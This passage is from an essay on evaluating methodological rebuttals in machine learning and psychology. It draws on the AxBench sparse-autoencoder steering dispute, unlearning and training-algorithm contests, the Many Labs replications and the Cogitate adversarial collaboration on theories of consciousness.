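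The count matters because the filter drops concepts rather than finding better features for them. Suppose 100 of the 500 concepts at layer 20 passed the strictest filter. The other 400 would average 0.230 in the unfiltered rerun, and the filter wouldn't help someone who wanted to steer toward one of them. If we counted each dropped concept as 0, the average over all 500 would be 0.109, well below the 0.293 without a filter.

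A filter like this still helps predict which features will work. But AxBench measures how well a method steers toward a concept chosen in advance. To use the output score for that, an experimenter would have to search all the SAE's features for the best one for each concept and keep every concept in the average.

*From Input to Output* reports coverage properly by plotting the average score against the share of 500 concepts that each filter retained, with the same texts and judge throughout. Its own filter, which uses a language model to assess both what activates a feature and what the feature does, gave an area under the curve 23.2% larger than no filter and 30.5% larger than filtering by output score. These figures imply that filtering by output score gave an area about 6% smaller than no filter.

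This team was promoting a rival filter and tested the smaller model at one layer. It says the result doesn't disprove the improvement Arad and colleagues reported on the larger model. Still, the output score didn't transfer to a second model under AxBench's rules, so users should check the score on their own model before relying on it.

Wang and colleagues also report beating the output score by an average of 52.52% across three models. To select the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token, they rank features by the size of that change, divide them into tiers, test the steering and keep the best tier for each SAE. This is extra tuning, so the comparison is fair only if the output score got a similar choice of tiers. Arad's method is now the baseline in these studies, and its proponents could object that it was applied wrong, as they did for SAEs.

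### New labels and new concepts

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs by a different route. They blamed AxBench's labels as well as its features, and replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each of 11 sites, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, they did the following:

1. Run the posts through Gemma-2-9B and record how often each SAE feature is active in each post.
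2. Match features to tags, such as "baseball", by how well the feature's activity predicts the tag.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features with output scores below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best matches.

They then steered the model with each feature and scored the answers as AxBench does. At several sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench's published results. Prompting still did better, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge.

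They also ran a control with 100 random features that had the usual automatic labels. Steering with these in the same way gave results close to AxBench's, so the way they steered and scored can't explain the improvement, unlike in the reply by Arad and colleagues, whose unfiltered rerun already scored far above the published result. The control used less sparse SAEs than the main experiment, but a separate comparison suggested that sparsity mattered little.

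Another comparison kept the automatic labels for both groups of features. The features from the new procedure still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, and adding the filter improved steering only modestly. This supports the objection that AxBench's choice of features hurt SAEs' performance, but it gives little evidence that filtering by output score is the remedy.

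However, Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the concepts. AxBench starts from a list of concepts and tests each method on all of them. Their procedure searches through many tags and features and keeps the pairs that match best, so it picks concepts that the SAE represents well. SAE-A also chose features by how well they detect a concept, but it had to cover every concept on AxBench's list, and it did not improve steering. Choosing the concepts may explain much of the difference.

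Prompting improved on the new concepts too, possibly because a model understands a short tag such as "baseball" more easily than a long automatic description. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but Jørgensen and Hansen used its old score, which was measured on AxBench's concepts. We therefore can't conclude that SAEs match LoRA on either set of concepts. The comparison with prompting is sounder because both methods used the same concepts and requests. SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating but was still behind on the overall score, so the remaining gap lies mostly in fluency or in addressing the request.

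To limit overfitting, they tuned the procedure only on layer 32 and seven of the sites, and it did similarly well on layer 17 and the other four. But they didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs. Their result supports the claim that some SAE features can steer one model well, but it doesn't establish a procedure that works on every model.

#### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

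Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each feature. This would be a serious objection if true, because features need different strengths. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength "independently for every concept", and each concept has its own feature. In the instructions published with their code, they tell users to pick the best strength but don't mention whether to do so for each concept. Wang and colleagues, who followed AxBench's procedure, chose a strength for each concept.

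The complaint is therefore almost certainly mistaken. The control with random features also suggests this, since it used a separate strength for each feature and still got scores close to AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more data to choose each strength. They tried 20 strengths, choosing on 15 requests at a time and scoring on the other five, whereas AxBench chose on five. Using more requests makes a bad choice less likely, but that is a much smaller advantage than they would have had if only they had tuned the strength for each feature.

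How to apply the strength is also unsettled. A person can add to a feature's value or *clamp* it, which means holding it at a fixed level. In an article on steering a Llama model toward the Eiffel Tower, dlouapre found that clamping works better, contrary to AxBench's result for Gemma. The article also found that only a narrow range of strengths works. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped both their selected features and the random ones they used as a control, so clamping can't explain why the selected features did better.

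### When the search comes from the original side

An improved result is easier to interpret when the same researchers run both the first and second tests. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues tested how well SAE features control a language model's ability to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They compared the SAE features with features computed from labels for each name's role in the sentence.

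In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov then compared three types of SAE and chose good ones with a simple rule that took little compute. The results were much better than before and matched the supervised features. The task and the supervised features came from the earlier work, so a change of test is less likely to explain the improvement. But two of the three SAE types were new, so the later result doesn't mean the first test was careless. The task is also so narrow that a good result on it is weak evidence about steering toward 500 different concepts.

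AxBench doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to either rebuttal. Its public leaderboard, which anyone can ask to join, lists the filtered SAEs with an average of 0.508, without mentioning the different judge or the missing count of concepts. That average covers only the two settings with the larger model, while the 0.894 for prompting covers all four. Prompting averaged 1.07 on the same two settings, so the gap between the published scores is 0.57 rather than the 0.39 implied by the leaderboard.

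Several of them worked to improve supervised steering instead. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a steering method to prefer answers that contain a concept when adding it and answers that omit the concept when suppressing it. RePS averages 0.720 on the leaderboard, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1, and at layer 10 of the smaller model it beats prompting by 0.756 to 0.698. When suppressing a concept, it also resisted jailbreaks that defeated prompts. A better implementation can help either side of a comparison, so a proponent who improves one method should expect others to improve theirs.

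### Reading a rebuttal that reports a higher score

The AxBench dispute suggests an order in which to check such a rebuttal:

1. Check that all methods faced the same items. If a filter drops some concepts, remove them from the baselines' averages too, because the surviving concepts may be easier for every method.
2. Have the same judge score everything. Arad and colleagues paid only $65 for their judge's ratings, and Jørgensen and Hansen published all their generated answers, so anyone can have them rated again.
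3. Look for a rerun of the original method under the new conditions, and subtract it from the improvement. Then change one thing at a time to find out what caused the rest.
4. Compare how much tuning each method got. If the proponents searched for better features, the baselines deserve a fresh search as well.
5. Find out what share of the items the improved score covers, and prefer a curve over a single threshold.

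For the third step, four scores are enough to separate the filter from the other changes. At layer 31, three of them exist:

| | Without the filter | With the filter at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's test | 0.140 | Not published |
| Test by Arad and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.470 |

We can roughly estimate the fourth score. At layer 31, it is $0.140+0.083=0.223$ if the filter adds the same number of points in both tests, or $0.140\times0.470/0.387\approx0.170$ if it multiplies the score by the same factor. At layer 20, the two estimates are 0.444 and 0.356. At each layer, both estimates are below ReFT-r1's score (0.401 at layer 31 and 0.630 at layer 20) and far below prompting. They are slightly to moderately above difference-in-means, which scored 0.158 at layer 31 and 0.322 at layer 20, though possibly on a larger set of concepts.

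Arad and colleagues may well be right that better features would make SAEs outperform one simple baseline, but their evidence doesn't show that SAEs match supervised methods. The missing scores would take little compute to get. Output scores for the 1,000 features at both layers take about 100 minutes to compute on one GPU, and AxBench's official code can do the rest.

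## Third step: let the proponents run the method

In the steering dispute, each team applied the methods and scored the results in its own way, so an outsider can't tell how much of the difference came from the methods. The two sides can avoid much of this arguing if the proponents apply the method themselves and somebody else scores the result.

Proponents can do more or less of the work. In the case of the phishing probe, there are four options:

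1. The evaluator downloads the team's trained probe and runs it on the test messages.
2. The evaluator trains the probe, but first sends the team the code and the planned settings so that the team can correct them.
3. The team submits a training program, and the evaluator runs it unchanged on messages the team has never seen.
4. The evaluator sends the team the test messages without labels. The team returns a score for each message, and the evaluator compares the scores with the labels.

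| What the proponents do | Objections this removes | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Release a checkpoint | Faulty training, poor training settings, an ingredient missing from the weights | Faulty use of the checkpoint, scope, measure, baseline |
| Review the settings | Poor settings and wrong version, as far as the proponents looked | Faulty execution, baseline, and usually scope and measure |
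| Submit code to a fixed contest | Faulty execution, poor settings, wrong version | Measure, scope, faults in the organizers' software, and baseline unless its own supporters submit it |
| Run everything themselves | The same, plus faults in the organizers' software | Measure, scope, baseline |

Qi and colleagues used released checkpoints and let TAR's developers choose which one to use. A review of the settings is useful only if the proponents say in writing what they checked.

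The last option gives the proponents the most control and makes it hardest for anyone else to see what they did. The phishing team, for example, could read the messages and label them by hand. The evaluator should therefore ask for the program afterwards and rerun it on some of the messages.

### Does the original authors' advice help?

Psychologists have tried to measure how much the original authors' advice improves a replication. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff repeated a 1994 study on thoughts of death. In that study, Americans who had just reflected on their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did.

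Klein and colleagues recruited 21 laboratories in the United States and randomly divided them into two groups. One group had to design the replication from the published paper without asking experts for help. The other followed a procedure that used advice and informal tips from several of the original authors. More than 2,200 people took part.

Neither group found the effect. Across all the laboratories, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The project therefore couldn't show whether advice helps teams detect an effect, because there may have been no effect to detect. It had no positive control, but a similar experiment on probes could include one. The organizers would first confirm that the developers' own probe still gets its published score, then give half the teams the developers' advice and the other half only the paper.

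Consulting the original authors didn't prevent objections either. At least one of them said they wouldn't run the study then, because data collection covered the months before and after Donald Trump's 2016 election. Klein and colleagues took steps to address this, but it may still limit the scope of the findings.

In 2020, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski also charged that the project had departed from its own plan. Pyszczynski had co-written the 1994 study. The critics read the plan as requiring at least 40 participants in each of the two conditions at every laboratory. When they analyzed only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect.

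In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues tested how much the choice of data mattered by analyzing 45 selections, varying such things as the minimum size of a laboratory and whether participants had to be white and born in the United States. In 43 of them, the data favored the hypothesis of no effect. The other two used less than half the data and favored an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7.

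With the critics' own selections, the estimates were 0.08, 0.14 and 0.18, but all three intervals included zero. The strictest selection kept only 225 people. Hoogeveen and colleagues think the plan allows more than one reading, so the critics may be right that the project departed from it. But their reading leaves too little data for a firm conclusion and doesn't establish the effect.

### Two unlearning contests

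A contest lets proponents apply their methods without controlling the test. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz et al., 2024) reports on one held in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model predicted people's age groups from photos of their faces, and entrants wrote programs to make it forget roughly 2% of its training photos. They submitted these programs without seeing the photos, the models or the attacks used for scoring. The organizers ran each program 512 times within a total limit of eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run.

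The standard of success was a model that had never seen the forgotten photos, so the organizers trained 512 of those from scratch. For each forgotten photo, they compared how confident the unlearned and retrained models were in the right answer, and looked for the rule that best told the two groups apart. If the rule has a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR, and $\delta$ is a small constant, the photo gets the value

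$$\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

An $\varepsilon$ near zero means that even the best rule is hardly better than guessing. Each full step of 0.5 in $\varepsilon$ halves the points for a photo. If the best rule makes each kind of error 40% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.4 and the photo gets full points. If it makes each kind 10% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.2 and the photo gets a sixteenth as many. The organizers then reduced the total for any loss of accuracy on other photos, so that nobody could win by ruining the model.

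The contest drew 1,121 teams. In a more thorough comparison afterwards, several of the leading entries beat methods from the literature. Four of the organizers had published two of those older methods, so they had no obvious motive to make the methods look bad. But the entrants had spent weeks improving this particular score, while the older methods' developers may have had other goals, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out. A proponent of an older method could still object that less effort went into it.

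Submitting code doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the result, either. The organizers left the fifth-placed entry out of their comparison because they couldn't reproduce it. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reused the top three entries and retuned their learning rates and training lengths to make the comparison fair in its recreated setup.

The second contest used language models with 1 and 7 billion weights that had memorized short stories and both invented and real biographies. The organizers asked for code instead of finished models because entrants would need the secret texts to produce a finished model (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 4*). Entrants could then retrain the original model on only the texts to keep and get a high score without unlearning anything.

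The final score was the average of three parts: forgetting the right texts while remembering the others, resisting an attack that tries to tell which texts the model was trained on, and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. To prevent wins by damaged models, the organizers required the larger model to score at least 0.371 on MMLU. These are some of its results:

| Team | Forgetting and remembering | Resisting the attack | MMLU | Final score |
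|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

SHA256 would have won without the MMLU requirement. The organizers had set that requirement beforehand, so nobody could accuse them of inventing it to exclude a particular team.

Teams could still object to the measure. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), by the second-placed team, argues that the attack score and the measure of overlap with the original text can't fully establish whether unlearning worked. The team had done very badly on the attack, but the overlap measure contributed to its excellent score of 0.944, so the criticism also applies to a result in its favor and is harder to dismiss as an excuse.

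The ranking depended partly on luck. Each team could submit up to five programs, and only the best counted. One team ran the same method with the same settings five times on the larger model, and its final scores had a standard deviation of 0.074 (Bronec and Helcl, 2025, *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*). If five equally good programs vary that much, the best will on average score about 0.086 above their mean. That is much larger than the 0.017 gap between second and third place, but much smaller than the winner's lead of 0.219.

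The organizers' baselines were weak because nobody was trying to make them win. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran four standard methods with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and noticed that these settings made the larger model forget too much and the smaller one too little. On the larger model, the basic unlearning recipe scored 0.243. AILS-NTUA won with a version of the same recipe that trained a small set of added weights and mixed the data more carefully. A contest can remove the objection about baselines only if each baseline has an entrant who wants it to succeed.

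### Proponents misapply their own methods too

Bronec and Helcl expected to do well with the larger model, but came eighth of the eleven teams listed in the organizers' report. An error in their submission script had stopped the unlearning after three passes through the data instead of 20. In their own tests, 20 passes with the same settings had given an average score of 0.489, about the same as the second-placed team's score, though on different data. They fixed the script before the organizers tested the smaller model, and came third with that model.

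Anyone who had judged the method by its first ranking would have been wrong, even though its proponents had written all the code. The objection would have been correct, but the mistake would have been the proponents' and not the evaluator's. The organizers might have caught the error with a positive control, by running each submission on the public data first and asking the team whether it expected that score.

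*AlgoPerf*, a contest between training algorithms under fixed tuning rules, provides more examples. In its first round, 10 teams submitted 18 entries. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* reports that, among entries that could try five settings, the winner trained networks about 28% faster than the baseline. Among entries that had to work without outside tuning, only one beat its baseline, by about 8%.

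That entry, Schedule-Free AdamW, trains with one set of weights and makes predictions with another, but some layers of the network were using averages calculated for the first set when predicting with the second. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that correcting this made training on one image task stable, although the entry still missed the target there. The correction relied on a change to the contest's software that gave entrants more control over those layers, so when an entry fails, the organizers may be partly responsible.

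Misapplication can also produce a false success. In the 2026 round, an entry based on AdEMAMix came second of 13. AdEMAMix adds a long-term memory of past training steps to the standard algorithm AdamW. The entry's settings phased in this memory over 500,000 steps, but the contest's tasks last 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the memory was hardly used. The entry did well because it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the memory came twelfth. Before crediting a method with a good result, the organizers should check that its distinctive part was active, for instance by rerunning the entry with that part switched off.

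Who submitted an entry also matters, because it may not have been the method's inventors. Two entries used the algorithm Muon and scored 0.285 and 0.423. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one difference between the entries at a time and found that better settings accounted for 0.109 of the 0.139 gap. A proponent of Muon who had seen only the lower score could have rightly blamed the settings, even though the score came from a contest.

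### Letting the proponents choose the task

Contest organizers usually choose the task, so proponents can still say it was the wrong one. A dispute in psychology about *ego depletion* led researchers to divide the work differently. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who use it on one task have less left for the next.

After a large replication cast doubt on ego depletion theory in 2016, two of its leading proponents, Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, objected to the task used in the study. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* concedes that researchers had used this task less than earlier ones, but doubts that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned it if the results had been positive. If so, they failed to meet the requirement that proponents apply an objection equally to successes. Still, they planned their own test, which is the best way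 to back up such an objection.

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports a large test led by Vohs. Experts on ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them and chose from those rated highest. In one version, people crossed out the letter "e" in a text under easy or difficult rules, then worked on unsolvable puzzles while experimenters measured how long they kept trying. Vohs made training videos and answered the laboratories' questions.

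The proponents had much less control over the analysis. An independent person collected the data and disguised the outcome measures, and separate analysts ran the planned tests. Vohs and Schmeichel saw the data only afterwards.

The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.30, the size the analysts had specified for comparison.

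The planned rules excluded 30% of the participants. A proponent could object to this and call the full data a success, because the effect with everyone included was 0.08 and statistically significant. But the estimate after exclusions was almost the same. It came from 2,463 people, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 if we ignore differences between laboratories, so an effect of 0.30 is very unlikely on these tasks.

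This result is hard to blame on incompetent or hostile evaluators. A proponent could still blame the experimenters at the 36 laboratories, but the project collected videos of those experimenters for independent raters to assess. A similar test for SAEs would let proponents choose a task on which they expect SAEs to beat simpler methods, and have others score the results.

### Bias, leaks and refusals

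Psychotherapy researchers use the term *researcher allegiance* for a researcher's preference for one therapy, often one they developed or practice. Trials may tend to favor the therapy their researchers prefer. One possible explanation is that developers are better at delivering their own therapy, in which case their results show how well it can work. Another is that they deliver the rival therapy badly, choose a favorable measure or leave disappointing results unpublished.

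RepNoise's developers tested their defense with a fine-tuning program whose mistakes probably weakened the attack. Letting developers train the defense makes use of their skill, but letting them also run the attack invites bias. It is better for proponents to apply their own method and for people with no stake in the outcome to test it. When the method is a jailbreak defense, the attackers should be as motivated to succeed as the defenders are.

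The same judge should also score all the entries, which was not the case on AxBench's leaderboard.

Entrants can learn about a hidden test from their scores on it. NeurIPS entrants could see their scores on a public leaderboard and keep adjusting their programs to raise them, so the organizers divided the photos into a new forget set and retain set for the final ranking. AlgoPerf's organizers altered some of the tasks after entrants could no longer change their code. Leaving out the altered tasks would have swapped only two places in the ranking with five settings, but knowing that tasks would be altered may have discouraged entrants from fitting their methods too closely to the public ones.

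The danger is greater when proponents run a defense on their own computers. They can see every attack and could quietly change the defense to block it before the next attack. The evaluator can prevent this by getting a copy of the defense before the test and rerunning some of the attacks on that copy.

Fair contests can also take a lot of compute. Scoring the first AlgoPerf round took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs, with roughly 3,469 hours for each entry that could try five settings. The organizers later recommended fewer repetitions and shorter time limits. A similar test of a single disputed probe might take almost no compute.

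Proponents may decline to take part because they lack time or computing power, distrust the organizers or expect to lose. An outsider usually can't tell which, so a refusal is weak evidence against the method. But if they decline even though the evaluator offered enough time, paid for the computing and let them question the task, their general complaint that the evaluator lacked skill deserves little weight. They can still point to a specific error. The evaluator should publish the invitation and the reply, then go ahead with a released checkpoint if there is one.

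### Expert hands and ordinary use

Medical researchers distinguish *efficacy*, how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, from *effectiveness*, how well it works in ordinary practice. A contraceptive pill is very reliable for people who take it on schedule and less reliable for people who sometimes forget. Both results are true, but a doctor advising a forgetful patient needs the second.

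When proponents run a test, it measures something close to efficacy. Kasimbeg and colleagues show how much the difference can matter for training algorithms. They tried 100 settings of each of four algorithms on nine tasks. Each score below is the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. A task counts as zero if the algorithm would need more than twice the time allowed.

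| Algorithm | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Median of the 100 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 0.063 |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 0 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 0 |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 0.427 |

Muon is the best choice for an expert who can tune it for every task. NAdamW is slightly better for someone who needs one setting for everything, and DiLoCo is by far the safest for someone who picks a setting blindly. The median result depends on how wide a range of settings the experimenters searched, so it's only a rough guide to what a beginner would get. Even so, proponents of Muon and DiLoCo could each produce an honest test that their algorithm wins.

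Unlearning methods also differ in how well they work for new users. Triantafillou and colleagues tested the leading NeurIPS entries on images of handwritten characters, using the original settings or a small search around them. Some entries still beat the older methods, but others lost to Random Label, a simple method that trains the model on random answers for the forget set. The researchers say more tuning might have changed the order, but a new user may not do it.

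Whether efficacy is enough for a safeguard depends on who will apply it. If a company publishes an open-weight model, the inventors of a tamper-resistant training method can apply it once before the release, and everyone who downloads the model gets the expert version. Evidence from the inventors' own implementation is then relevant if it covers this model. But a probe may need retraining and a new threshold each time a company changes its model. If the inventors won't be there to help, somebody should test the probe with engineers who have only the paper and the code.

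A badly applied safeguard is also harder to notice than a badly tuned training algorithm. Slow training is obvious, but a model that has gone through three passes of unlearning instead of 20 may seem normal until someone asks for the information it was supposed to forget. Inventors whose method is easy to misapply should therefore supply a test with it, such as a set of phishing messages and the score that a correctly trained probe must reach on them. Users whose probe scores lower will then know that they need help. Without such a test, the inventors should claim only that the safeguard works when they apply it themselves.

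Running both kinds of test can distinguish a bad method from one that is hard to use. Suppose the phishing team catches 91% of the hidden phishing requests, while three outside groups working from the paper catch about 62%. Then the team was right that the evaluator's result didn't show what the probe can do, but a company training the probe without the team's help should still expect to catch about 62%.

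## Fourth step: agree the protocol before the results

Even if the phishing team runs its own probe, it can argue afterwards that the test messages were unsuitable or that the baseline got more tuning. These complaints are much weaker if the team approved the messages and the tuning beforehand. Researchers have three established ways to commit to a test before anyone knows the result.

### Three ways to commit in advance

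*Preregistration* is the simplest. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, describe it as specifying what you are going to do and what you expect to find before you carry out a study. Someone evaluating the phishing probe would:

1. Write down the prediction, the 30 combinations of settings to try, the test messages and the score that counts as failure.
2. Upload this plan to a public website that records the date.
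3. Run the study as planned.
4. Report every departure from the plan.

A dated plan counters the suspicion that the evaluator tried several analyses and published the one that made the probe look worst. It doesn't show that the evaluator planned to use the probe well, because the probe's developers may not see the plan until they read the results.

In a *registered report*, the evaluator sends the planned methods to a journal before collecting data, reviewers ask for changes, and the editor promises to publish the study whatever the results. Once the results are in, the reviewers check that the evaluator followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data. If the editor invites proponents of the method being tested to review the plan, the proponents have to raise their objections while the evaluator can still act on them. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023)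 warns that people use "preregistration" for both reviewed and unreviewed plans, so it helps to check which kind a study had.

In an *adversarial collaboration*, the two sides design the test together:

1. They find an experiment for which they predict different results.
2. Each side writes down its prediction and says which results would count against it.
3. Both sides sign the protocol, usually along with a neutral team.
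4. The neutral team collects and analyzes the data.
5. They publish together, and each side can add its own interpretation.

| Design | Who signs | What they commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | The evaluator | Following the plan and reporting departures |
| Registered report | The evaluator and the journal's editor | The evaluator follows the plan, and the journal publishes any result |
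| Adversarial collaboration | Both sides and the neutral team | Both sides accept the test and how to read each outcome |

In all three, people should sign before data collection starts.

According to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen, 2026), the first explicit collaboration of this kind joined two teams whose experiments had given very different results. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder toward goals they helped to set. They designed joint experiments with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, and traced much of the difference to how each team had applied the same idea. When assigning a goal, Latham's experimenters explained the reasons for it, while Erez's just announced it.

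Sometimes rival researchers can resolve a disagreement just by talking. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) draws on 15 teams of rivals brought together by a computational neuroscience conference. Some teams found that most of their disagreement came from using the same word differently. The format also requires each side to state its auxiliary assumptions and which cases its theory covers, which proponents otherwise tend to do only after a failure.

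Advance commitment is harder to verify in machine learning than in psychology. Recruiting a thousand participants takes months, but a team can train a probe in an hour, look at the result and then "preregister" the experiment. The registration date can't rule this out. It is safer for someone else to hold the test items, or to draw them after both sides have submitted their code.

### Many Labs 5: does a more faithful protocol rescue the effect?

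Psychologists have tested the objection directly. In 2015, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported that many published findings failed to replicate. Critics blamed small samples and replications that hadn't followed expert advice.

For Many Labs 5, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) selected ten of these replications. The original authors had expressed concerns about each design before data collection, and only one of the ten replications had produced a statistically significant effect. The team revised the ten protocols and put them through formal peer review. Several laboratories then ran both the old and the revised version of each study, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study.

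Effects are given as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| Replications in the 2015 project | 0.11 |
| Old protocol, run again | 0.04 |
| Revised protocol | 0.05 |

The revised protocols raised the effect by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis, which is about 0.6% or 4% of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37. If unfaithful protocols had caused the failures, the revised ones should have closed much of that gap.

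The complaint about small samples doesn't explain the gap either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$, a study needs roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh} r}\right)^2+3$$

participants. That is about 55 people for an effect of 0.37 and about 3,100 for an effect of 0.05. More participants can therefore reveal a small effect, but they can't turn it into a large one. Combining all the evidence, including the original studies, Ebersole and colleagues put the ten effects between 0.00 and 0.15, on average 78% smaller than first reported.

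The original authors had raised their concerns before the failure, which is one of the four tests of a good objection from the second step, but those concerns made almost no difference to the results. An objection raised early isn't an excuse invented afterwards, but it can still be wrong.

This result is weaker evidence on whether expert review helps in general. As in Many Labs 4, there may have been almost no effect for a better protocol to find. An average over ten studies can also hide a single study where the revision mattered. And settings can matter far more in machine learning, as they did for the unlearning method KL Min. The low success rate in psychology is a good reason to rerun a test before believing an objection, but it doesn't show that alignment objections fail equally often.

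### Cogitate: both sides signed and still disagreed

In 2018, a group of neuroscientists called the Cogitate consortium began planning an adversarial collaboration between proponents of two theories of consciousness. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, we become conscious of something when regions including the front of the brain broadcast information about it to the rest. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how a network combines information, and its proponents expect to find it mainly toward the back of the brain.

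*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the agreement. Leading proponents of both theories, including Stanislas Dehaene for workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory, endorsed the predictions. The protocol specified which outcomes would support, refute or challenge each theory, and neutral laboratories would run the experiments.

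*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the first experiment. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity in three ways, one of which used electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients. For the other two, analysts refined their methods on a third of the data, registered the final version and then applied it to the rest.

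| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what we see? | The front held the type of picture, but mostly not which way a face was turned | The back held both, as predicted |
| How long does the activity last? | The front responded when a picture appeared, but not when it disappeared, as the theory had predicted | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, as predicted, but information about which way a face was turned faded |
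| Which areas synchronize? | The agreed measure found no predicted link to the front, though another measure did | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back was missing |

None of the study's 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted response to both the start and the end of a picture. The same analysis found that response in ten electrodes in visual areas, a positive control showing that it could detect the pattern.

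#### What they argued about afterwards

The proponents wrote their own interpretations to accompany the results. Dehaene suggested that people may have stopped thinking about a picture before it disappeared and so never noticed the end. This explanation had some basis in the protocol, which had predicted a response to the end of a picture only if the person consciously noticed it. But the experiment didn't measure whether people noticed, so defenders of workspace theory could attribute a missing response to people not noticing.

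Tononi and his colleagues blamed the missing synchrony partly on having only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The pandemic had made it harder to recruit patients, and the agreement didn't say how few electrodes would make the test inconclusive. Tononi's side also complained that the analysts had relaxed an agreed rule for selecting electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues report that a stricter selection gave similar results, which largely answers that complaint.

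*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* defends workspace theory on different grounds. It argues that the experiment couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because everyone could see the pictures clearly. This is correct, but the protocol had left that comparison for a second experiment, in which people would fail to notice some of the pictures. This objection limits what we can learn about the theory from the first experiment, but it doesn't excuse the failed prediction.

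People who hadn't signed felt no obligation to accept the test. The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper and objected that the team had not carefully specified where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter in which 124 experts called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Another critic, Joel Snyder, argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

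Ferrante and colleagues decline to give a verdict and invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They had agreed how to judge each prediction, but they say researchers still lack a formal way to combine predictions of different importance. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes how a related consortium has tried to fill this gap by registering a Bayesian scheme for comparing the theories along with each side's predictions.

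Agreeing on a test can also make it less relevant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that rival theories may need extra assumptions to predict anything about the same experiment, and that the compromise experiment may test something peripheral to the theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* adds that these projects take years, cost a lot and compare only a few of the more than two dozen theories of consciousness.

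The Cogitate study made the argument more specific. Dehaene's reply implies that the missing response should appear if people have a reason to watch for the end of a picture. Tononi's implies that denser recordings should show lasting synchrony. Researchers can test both predictions. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) already sets out further tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who praised the study, told the Times that the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

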